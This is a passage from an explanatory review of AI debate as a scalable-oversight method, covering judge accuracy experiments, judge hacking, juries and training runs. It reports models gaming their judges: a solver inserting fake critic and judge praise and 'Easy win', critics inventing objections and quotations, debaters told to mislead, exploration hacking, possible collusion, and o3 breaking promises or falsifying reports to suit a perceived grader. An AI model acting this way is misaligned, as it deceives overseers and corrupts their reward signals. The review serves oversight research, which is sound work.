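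Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but that everyone with unlimited time got right. Only the debaters could read the story. The judge saw their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

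The researchers compared debate with consultancy, and repeated both with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

With human experts, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). The comparison is imperfect because the team began collecting debates in February but developed the consultancy condition only in June. Debates were also about a third shorter. The researchers estimate that faulty and ambiguous questions would limit even an ideal judge to about 92.5% accuracy.

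GPT-4 debated poorly, often repeating quotations it had already used, and was even worse at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it advised them to choose the wrong answer, but only 74% when it advised them to choose the right one. A judge who catches an adviser in a clumsy lie knows which answer to reject, but one who catches nothing may still suspect a lie. The human advisers lied more skilfully and deceived judges 40% of the time.

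These percentages don't show how confident the judges were. The researchers scored each judge by the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who says 50–50 and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where they would have scored higher by saying 50–50 at the start. A few confident mistakes can lower the average this much, since a judge who gives the right answer a 1% chance scores about −6.6. If the judge's confidence sets the debaters' rewards, confident mistakes also give the largest rewards for wrong answers.

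### Why the judges chose wrongly

Michael and colleagues read every debate and consultancy between people in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and labelled each error with one or more causes.

| Cause | Wrong consultancies | Wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the right answer left out important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from that side | 20% | 38% |
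| The other side appealed to a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| The side with the right answer didn't respond to its opponent | 0% | 21% |
| The judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |
| The judge relied on superficial behaviour | 8% | 13% |
| The question was faulty | 4% | 13% |
| The judge changed sides and stopped at once | 4% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style swayed the judge | 8% | 8% |
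| The judge couldn't get the key evidence from the adviser | 52% | – |

The percentages come from only about 25 sessions of each kind, so 8% is two sessions. Even so, the main causes of error differ between the formats. In consultancy, the judge has to guess what a dishonest adviser is hiding. In debate, the opponent can supply the missing evidence but may fail to, or the judge may overlook it.

Some of these mistakes look easy to prevent. In a third of the wrong debates, the judge stopped either after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to respond to the judge's final reasoning. A rule requiring another round would give them that chance. More skilled debaters should also leave out less evidence. But a more skilled opponent will be better at finding the judge's false intuitions, and a rule about the number of rounds would not remove those intuitions.

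The judges also had unusual advantages. Most were experienced debaters who learned the correct answer after each session and could adjust their approach. The two best judges judged all 36 of their debates between people correctly. A developer who needs thousands of verdicts may not find enough judges like them.

### Whether persuasive debaters mislead judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training AI debaters to win would just make them better at persuading people of anything, true or false. The debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

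This is possible because both debaters improve. The one defending the right answer has more supporting text to quote, so it may gain more from learning to choose good quotations. A lone adviser who becomes more persuasive has no opponent to challenge it. Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with skilled human debaters and consultants. Accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, though neither change is statistically clear alone.

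In these experiments, the debaters could support their arguments with quotations that the judge knew were genuine. More persuasive debaters might do more harm where the judge has no such evidence.

Human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were right in 83% of 953 judgments across debates and consultancies. The causes of error resemble those in the earlier study. In most of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had argued poorly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Judges misread the exchange or missed key evidence in 25% of the debates and 11% of the consultancies they got wrong. They found 9% of the misjudged debates hard to follow even when they paid attention. In consultancy, the most common problem was again failing to draw out the key evidence. In 14% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge followed the adviser without any plausible evidence.

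### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in those experiments had no prior opinions to defend about obscure science fiction stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead used factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people hold strong beliefs. They compared judges who held mainstream views with judges who were sceptical. Debate made human judges more accurate, though the gain was smaller than in the later study by Carro and colleagues. AI judges told to play a particular person, from a description, did better than both human judges and AI judges without such a role.

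A judge may also have an opinion about the AI system. In most consultancy experiments, a judge who always trusts the adviser is right only half the time. Real systems are often right, so always trusting them is a much harder strategy to beat. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time alone. People who could chat with the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, still no better than if they had always accepted the model's answer.

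In a larger experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, then let them do research online. Half also received the model's advice on what to look up. The advice did not help overall, and after their research both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including its wrong ones. Neither experiment tested a debate of several rounds, but they show that a judge who can look things up may still look for confirmation.

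### Debates about unfamiliar science

In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have opinions but little knowledge, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build reliable ones. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal.

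The participant then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Unlike Rahman and colleagues, the researchers had each person judge only one debate, so that earlier debates could not influence the verdict. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses across all their experiments.

| What the judges saw or did | Sample | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
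|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then decided by majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with weights for confidence | The same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from an ordinary debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each, after correcting for multiple comparisons). After debates, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 switched the other way. After consultancies, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy still raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

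This is good evidence that debate moves people towards the truth, but weak evidence that it makes them reliable. Before the debates, the accuracy of judges in ordinary debates was well below the 50% expected from guessing. Random guessing would match or beat their final score about 9% of the time. With groups this small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance.

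Debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among people whose general belief about the subject was wrong, and from 62% to 70% among people whose belief was right. Neither increase is statistically significant within its own group. If the figures are roughly right, a judge who starts with a wrong belief is still more likely than not to reward the wrong debater.

These judges did much worse than those in the study by Michael and colleagues, probably in part because they couldn't check the debaters' claims. In the debate about US policy on supersonic flight, one debater said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist. There was no source text, so neither debater could show the judge a quotation that the software had verified, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up. A judge who had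 never heard of Concorde could only compare the two assertions.

The related questions tested whether people had learned something general. After the debate about 1970s policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Final accuracy on these questions was almost the same as after an ordinary debate, and Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit therefore carries over. But this accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two conditions could plausibly be 13 to 15 points in either direction.

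Judges were more often right when they were confident. Among people who read debates on their own or before a group discussion, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% for those who gave their confidence as at least 85. This supports Bowman's proposal to give a large reward only when the judge is confident. But only 28% of verdicts had confidence that high, and a quarter of those were still wrong.

### Mixed results with AI judges

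Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. Most of these models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did.

| AI judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
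| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a much smaller model, were statistically significant. To create judges with wrong opinions, the researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. The researchers had told the models to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the instruction to hold it, so this part of the experiment is weak evidence of how AI judges treat their own mistakes.

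Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to need their help, and Gemma too weak to follow them. Human judges don't fit this account neatly, because they benefited from debate even though the researchers presume the gap was largest for them. The information a debate supplies may matter more than the size of the gap. A judge who lacks a fact can learn it from a debate, but an AI judge that already has the fact gets mainly a well-written argument for the wrong answer.

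### Mistakes that a debater can exploit

A judge's accuracy in an experiment is an average, but a debater in training can look for the cases where the judge fails. If a judge chooses the wrong winner at random in 20% of debates, the right answer still wins 80% of the time, so training still favours it. Buhl and colleagues expect such random errors to average out over many debates. However, a judge who is always persuaded by one kind of argument consistently rewards debaters for using it. Winning by exploiting systematic errors is called judge hacking. Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires a limit on these errors, but nobody knows how low that limit has to be.

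In a recursive debate, a single error by the judge can decide the outcome. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25, and the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime. Alice counts 91 as prime and gets everything else right. In each round, Bob disputes the half of the range where her count is false, until only 91 is left. He knows that 91 is 7 × 13, but Alice wins unless he can convince the judge. Although the judge is wrong about only one number in 100, Alice can make every debate end on that number.

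Voudouris, Witte and Akata raise this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the three researchers show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that tests should cover the worst claims a debater could steer the judge towards. None of the accuracy figures from human judges comes from such a test. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements and assigned them to the debaters. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their student debaters may have missed successful dishonest strategies.

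One remedy, proposed by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, is to let Bob overturn the judge's answers to a small share of questions, say 1%. In the example, he would overturn the ruling on 91 and win. But if Alice honestly says 25, a dishonest Bob could beat her by overturning the correct ruling that 97 is prime. Alice can therefore win only with a claim that holds even if a few rulings are wrong, such as "there are between 20 and 30 primes up to 100".

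The rule doesn't require anyone to know where the judge's errors are, but it does require the errors to be rare. Whether they are rare depends on which questions the developer counts. People might misjudge only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might ask them almost exclusively those questions. A commenter asked how developers could choose the percentage without correct answers to compare with the judges' rulings. The suggestions in reply were to pay for more careful judgments by larger teams, or to raise the percentage until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. The second method would set the limit by how useful the system remains, which isn't evidence that the limit is safe.

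In practice, Bob also can't write out in advance every answer he would overturn, so the researchers would save a copy of him at the start and ask the copy about each ruling, as in cross-examination. The copy would have to work out a great deal before the debate began.

### Juries

A simpler idea is to use several judges. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the same institute, asks whether pooling people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges, or letting judges talk to one another would reduce systematic error. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment, limited attention and limited expertise among the bottlenecks in human supervision. Using several judges might help with inattention, since they are unlikely to all overlook the same argument by chance, but it will help less with a bias they all share.

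If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. But if a question misleads people so that each judge has a 60% chance of being wrong, adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely, at 65% with three judges and 71% with seven.

Carro and colleagues' voting results fit this pattern. The researchers formed groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate separately. When votes were weighted by confidence, the 36 groups in which most members had the right general belief reached 86% accuracy, while the 36 in which most had the wrong one reached 44%. Weighted voting gave the right answer in only two more groups than simple majority voting, both before and after the debate. The number of groups with the right answer rose by 14 after the debate under both methods.

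Discussing a debate did not make judges significantly more accurate. When groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the debate with two AI models became slightly more accurate, but the gain could have been due to chance.

AI juries were worse at resisting pressure. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven copies that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time, and the panels' accuracy rose from 58% to 64% during discussion. The researchers also gave the mixed panels varied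 personal descriptions, so the mix of models may not be what caused the improvement. Carro and colleagues did not test whether mixed panels would do better by voting separately, and none of their juries faced debaters trained to exploit what the judges had in common.

### Asking judges about honesty

None of these accuracy figures shows whether judges can recognise a false claim or an insincere debater. A judge can choose the right answer despite believing several false statements, or because the liar wrote badly.

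Michael and colleagues noted that judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although the researchers had not told them to punish lies heavily. People may therefore judge debaters on their conduct even when their instructions are about answers. This can lead to errors, because debaters with the wrong answer sometimes persuaded the judge that their opponent had lied. In other cases, the debater with the right answer had misread the story.

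To test the instructions directly, researchers would have to give the same debates to three groups of judges. They would ask one group to choose the right answer, another to rule on a particular disputed claim, and the third to choose the more honest debater. They would then check all the verdicts against all three standards. They could see, for example, how many right answers a developer would lose by telling judges to look for honesty, and how many more misleading arguments those judges would catch.

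Ordinary debates would be little use for this, because the debater with the right answer is nearly always the honest one too. To separate the two, the researchers could allow the debater with the right answer to mislead, and give its opponent a copy of the story without the decisive pages, so that the opponent sincerely defended a wrong answer. Afterwards, each debater would mark which of its own statements it had disbelieved or had meant to be misleading, and independent readers with the full story would check the claims. Human debaters could mark their statements more credibly than AI models, whose reports about their own beliefs are hard to verify.

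To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 75% accuracy, the experiment would need about 330 independent judgments for each instruction, or nearly 1,000 in all. That is about twice as many as Carro and colleagues collected from people.

The debaters would also need to know which instruction the judge had received, at least in a second round of the experiment. A debater has a reason to show the best evidence for its side if the judge is deciding which answer is correct. If it knows that the judge is looking for dishonesty, it may spend its turns on accusations, and judges have sometimes believed false ones.

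## What models learn when they are trained to win the verdict

The debaters that human judges faced in those experiments were not learning from the verdicts. When training rewards whatever wins, a judge's rare mistakes can become common. Suppose a judge assesses ordinary solutions perfectly but accepts any solution that contains a certain confident phrase. If 1% of solutions contain the phrase and 30% of all solutions are wrong, the judge errs on about 0.3% of them and would look almost perfect in a test. But solutions with the phrase always win, so training makes them more frequent. Once every solution contains it, the same judge accepts everything and errs 30% of the time.

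### Two early training experiments

Ordinary feedback training can teach models to persuade human judges that wrong answers are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human approval as the reward. People then had three minutes to assess an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to assess a program. Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

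Khan and colleagues had made debaters more persuasive without training them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to win debates against itself about stories hidden from the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge became about 4 percentage points more accurate, while training an adviser to persuade it without an opponent brought no such gain. Because the researchers assigned the answers, training could improve the debaters' arguments but not their choice of answer.

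### Google DeepMind's training runs

In the August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the solver wrote its own answers, so the researchers could see whether training made those answers more accurate. The model in training was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the fixed judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

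The researchers compared debate with training in which the judge saw only the solution. They also ran one experiment with the reference answers as the reward, to estimate the best result they could expect.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Solver's peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 1 | 77.3% |

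Using the reference answers raised the peak by 4.67 points over the judge alone, and debate raised it by 2.11 points. The researchers report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap because 2.11 is 45% of 4.67. This percentage is not the share of the solver's mistakes that debate prevented.

The percentage is also imprecise because it depends on a single run with reference answers. If the true peak for that method were 75.9%, the bottom of the researchers' 95% range, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

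They consider it more important that the solver stayed near its peak accuracy. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, whereas without one it fell. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that must be stopped at the right moment is of little use. Debate took longer to peak, partly because only half of the training examples taught the model to solve problems.

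Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are no better than chance. Plain accuracy can hide judge hacking when most answers are right. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 81% and the coefficient is 0.53. If the solver then learns to make almost everything look convincing, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 72%, but the coefficient falls to 0.20. In the training runs, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

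### How the solver fooled the judge

The unopposed solver learned to add comments to its solutions in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions had such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. During this training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile, one at a time, during the day. The secretary always types the top letter, and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task was to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 was always typed first. On that assumption, any combination of the first seven letters could follow it, which gave 2⁷, or 128, orders.

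But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, which makes 704 in all. After giving its wrong answer, the solver made up remarks from a critic who could find no flaws, made up praise from the judge, and added the words "Easy win". The real judge repeated the solver's argument and accepted it.

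A trick like this can spread quickly because it works on any problem, whereas a mathematical technique works only on some. Kenton and colleagues found support for this when they trained models on a fifth of the problems. The model trained on reference answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had trained on, and the difference was smaller for the model trained on the judge's rewards. The researchers infer that learning to persuade a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does.

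A critic can draw the judge's attention back to the mathematics. In another problem, the solver gave about 15.86 as the minimum of an expression. The critic explained in a few sentences that the expression could never equal this value, because the solver had relied on a sum that the variables cannot produce. The judge tried and failed to find the true minimum, about 15.97, but it confirmed the critic's point and ruled against the solver. Its verdict depended on that one narrow claim, although it had been instructed to assess the final answer.

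### Why the critics needed word limits

The researchers used two prompts for the critic. The "Honest Broker" prompt described misleading the judge as a failure. The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt instructed the critic not to concede if it found no mistake, but to tell the judge which part of the solution to examine most carefully.

Neither prompt changed which behavior was rewarded. When the solution is correct, a critic that confirms this gets no reward if all eight votes go to the solver, but it gets 0.125 if it invents an objection that wins one vote.

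Without a word limit, the critiques also kept getting longer. The judge tended to favour long critiques, so the critic soon won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. All four debate runs behind the 74.7% figure had such a limit. The three limits gave similar accuracy, though critics allowed 150 words used more bold type and emphatic language.

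Kenton and colleagues think debaters will hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. A word limit is a crude restriction because it also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Without an answer key, a developer could still notice that a critic was winning almost every debate, but a milder imbalance would be harder to detect.

Ignorance alone doesn't explain the critic's bluffing. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the solver fixed and used the reference answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too hard to change.

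The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. The solver hacked this judge faster, and a critic protected it less than it had protected the standard judge. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy almost to the level the standard judge had reached with a critic alone. But the debates were unpleasant to read, because the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver replied in capitals with accusations of its own.

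In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues explain why they can tolerate a critic that lies. Only the solver's first answer matters once the model is in use, so the method counts as working if the solver's answers improve. The critic is like a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty.

A weakness of this defence is that the same model plays both parts. Training rewards the model for right answers as the solver and for successful bluffs as the critic, and the developer then deploys it. The model might bluff only as the critic, but the accuracy figures don't measure this. The researchers leave the question of whether debate training reduces deception to future work.

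### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a very similar experiment that another team ran at about the same time. That team also trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics with a weaker judge, and the solver's accuracy rose. But the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate during training.

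The critics in that experiment used harsh, emotional language to call correct solutions inadequate, often complaining that the solutions were not complete proofs. This moved the judge's attention from whether the answer was right to whether the argument met some higher standard. Critics who spoke twice learned to agree with the solution first and attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

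Accuracy can still rise with such a judge, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A judge that accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones rejects most right answers, but a right answer still gets four times the reward of a wrong one on average. If the critic wins every debate, right and wrong answers get the same reward, so training doesn't push the solver toward right answers. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the Google DeepMind runs without word limits.

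The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Google DeepMind | The other team |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Easier; the model had almost mastered them |
| Limit on the solver's reasoning | None reported | 768 tokens, to make the problems harder for it |
| Restriction on critiques | 50 to 150 words | No comparable word limit |
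| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Fell during training |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems and the ability of the models. This explanation is plausible because a model that can already solve a problem has little left to learn except persuasion. But the word limits may matter just as much, since critics at Google DeepMind also overwhelmed the judge when they had no limit. Nobody has varied these conditions separately, and the other team's results come from one run per set-up.

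### Debaters with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers by first solving the problem correctly in its private reasoning, then planning a subtle error. Early in training, it sometimes revealed this instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By late in training, its solutions were indistinguishable from those of a solver with ordinary instructions.

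Even without a critic, the reward for answers that looked right was enough to make the solver abandon the instruction. This took about a fifth of the training in one set-up. Once the solver had started trying to win, having a critic kept the judge more reliable.

The researchers call this a mild test. A prompt gives the model an instruction but no lasting aim, and the model loses nothing by abandoning the instruction. A model with a lasting aim might engage in exploration hacking. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have tried to build models that do this by persistently underperforming on certain topics during debate training. Two misaligned debaters could also collude. Kenton and colleagues say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win, so they would start training before the models were misaligned enough to cooperate against the judge.

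### When a critic improves the verdict

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines which critics are useful, without training any models. Its researchers measured how well a judge labelled solutions as right or wrong, first when only the solver argued for its solution and then when a critic joined in. The critic could agree with the solution. They tested 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. Their score gave right and wrong solutions equal weight, so a judge couldn't do well by accepting every solution.

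| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the work much less often once it had a critic, and summarised the criticism as if it were testimony. In the three successful pairs, the critic classified solutions more accurately than the judge, and the judge verified the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable ones.

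Where the critic helped, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for right ones stayed about the same. This is useful for training because reinforcing a wrong solution does more harm than withholding a reward from a right one. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

The paper recommends checking before deployment whether the critic classifies better than the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. During training, one check at the start may not be enough, because a critic that gives reliable advice at first may not do so later. The critics at Google DeepMind, for example, stopped conceding as training went on.

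Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to estimate the effects of training using less compute. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the judge's favorite from a small random sample of solutions. Choosing from a larger sample puts more pressure on the judge, much as longer training does. The researchers could also vary this pressure separately for the solver and the critic.

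On programming problems with no critic, more selection made the solver win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic reversed this, lowering the solver's win rate and raising its accuracy. Also selecting the critic's most effective critiques did not significantly improve results further. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs, where giving the solver more room to think worked better than debate.

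If an ordinary critic is enough, training one against the solver may be unnecessary. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite because their preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. The two results are compatible if a solver needs long training to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's method can only pick from solutions the model already writes, so it can't reveal a habit that develops gradually and spreads across problems, such as impersonating the judge. Its main experiment also covered only 28 problems, and the critics could not reason privately. They sometimes named several false flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

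### Honesty or the grader's approval

A model that gives right answers in training may be trying to answer correctly or to please the judge. The two aims produce the same behaviour whenever the judge is right. A judge who grades honesty faces the same problem, because the judge could be rewarding the model for being honest or for being honest only when it thinks its honesty is being graded.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the system grading it rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership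 demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

Each copy then had to complete a programming task that required a certain file-editing tool, but it first had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
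| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to the grader's perceived preferences. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports. In tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, later versions again tended to follow the grader's preferences more, though by amounts that varied between tasks. How they prioritized other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

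One limit of the method is that both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. Also, the o3 run was not a debate, so it doesn't show how strong this effect would be in debate training.

The late version kept its promise most reliably when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a judge who consistently rewarded honesty might get a great deal of it during training. But the model's honesty depended heavily on that belief, and the judge could not tell this from the transcripts. Højmark and colleagues expect such behaviour to break down when the model thinks that nobody is grading it or that the grader wants something else.

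Rewarding correct answers has the same problem, but developers can detect it more easily. On a problem with an answer key, a solver that only tries to please the judge will eventually submit wrong answers that the judge likes, as the unopposed solver at Google DeepMind did. Near the end of its solution about the letters, that solver repeated "To be rewarded" several times. Its prompt used similar words, so the repetition is weak evidence about its aims, but the invented praise shows that it was writing for the judge.

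Debate can reduce the number of cases in which the answer that pleases the judge is wrong. Kenton and colleagues see this as its main contribution to alignment. They worry that a model rewarded for cheating on one task may learn that the ends justify the means, and they consider preventing such rewards more important than training on datasets about honesty. More accurate verdicts reward cheating less often, but they don't show what a model would do if it believed the judge had changed its mind. Researchers could test this by giving trained debaters the same kind of invented documents.

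### Which instructions training has tested

Almost all this evidence concerns judges instructed to assess whether an answer is correct. The tasks were mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and questions about stories, all of which have an answer key, so correctness was easier to measure than honesty.

Even the judge at Google DeepMind assessed more than the answer. The researchers instructed it to count a solution as incorrect if the solution relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, unless the theorem was standard undergraduate material. They added this rule because the solver might cite results that don't exist. A solver could therefore lose with the right answer because of how it had argued, which makes the rule a small test of conduct. The researchers did not measure the rule's effect separately.

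Fewer experiments have had the judge rule on smaller pieces. In one test without a critic, Kenton and colleagues had the solver write its work in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. This is weak evidence against judging individual claims, because no opponent chose which step to dispute and the judge still had to rule on the final answer. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou came closer to testing this by training language models on prover-estimator debate, where rewards depend on estimates for individual claims. They designed the rewards to match the theory but still found that the incentives were misaligned.

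None of these training runs rewarded a debater for being more honest than its opponent. The work on lie detectors and confessions rewarded honesty, but the models had no opponent.
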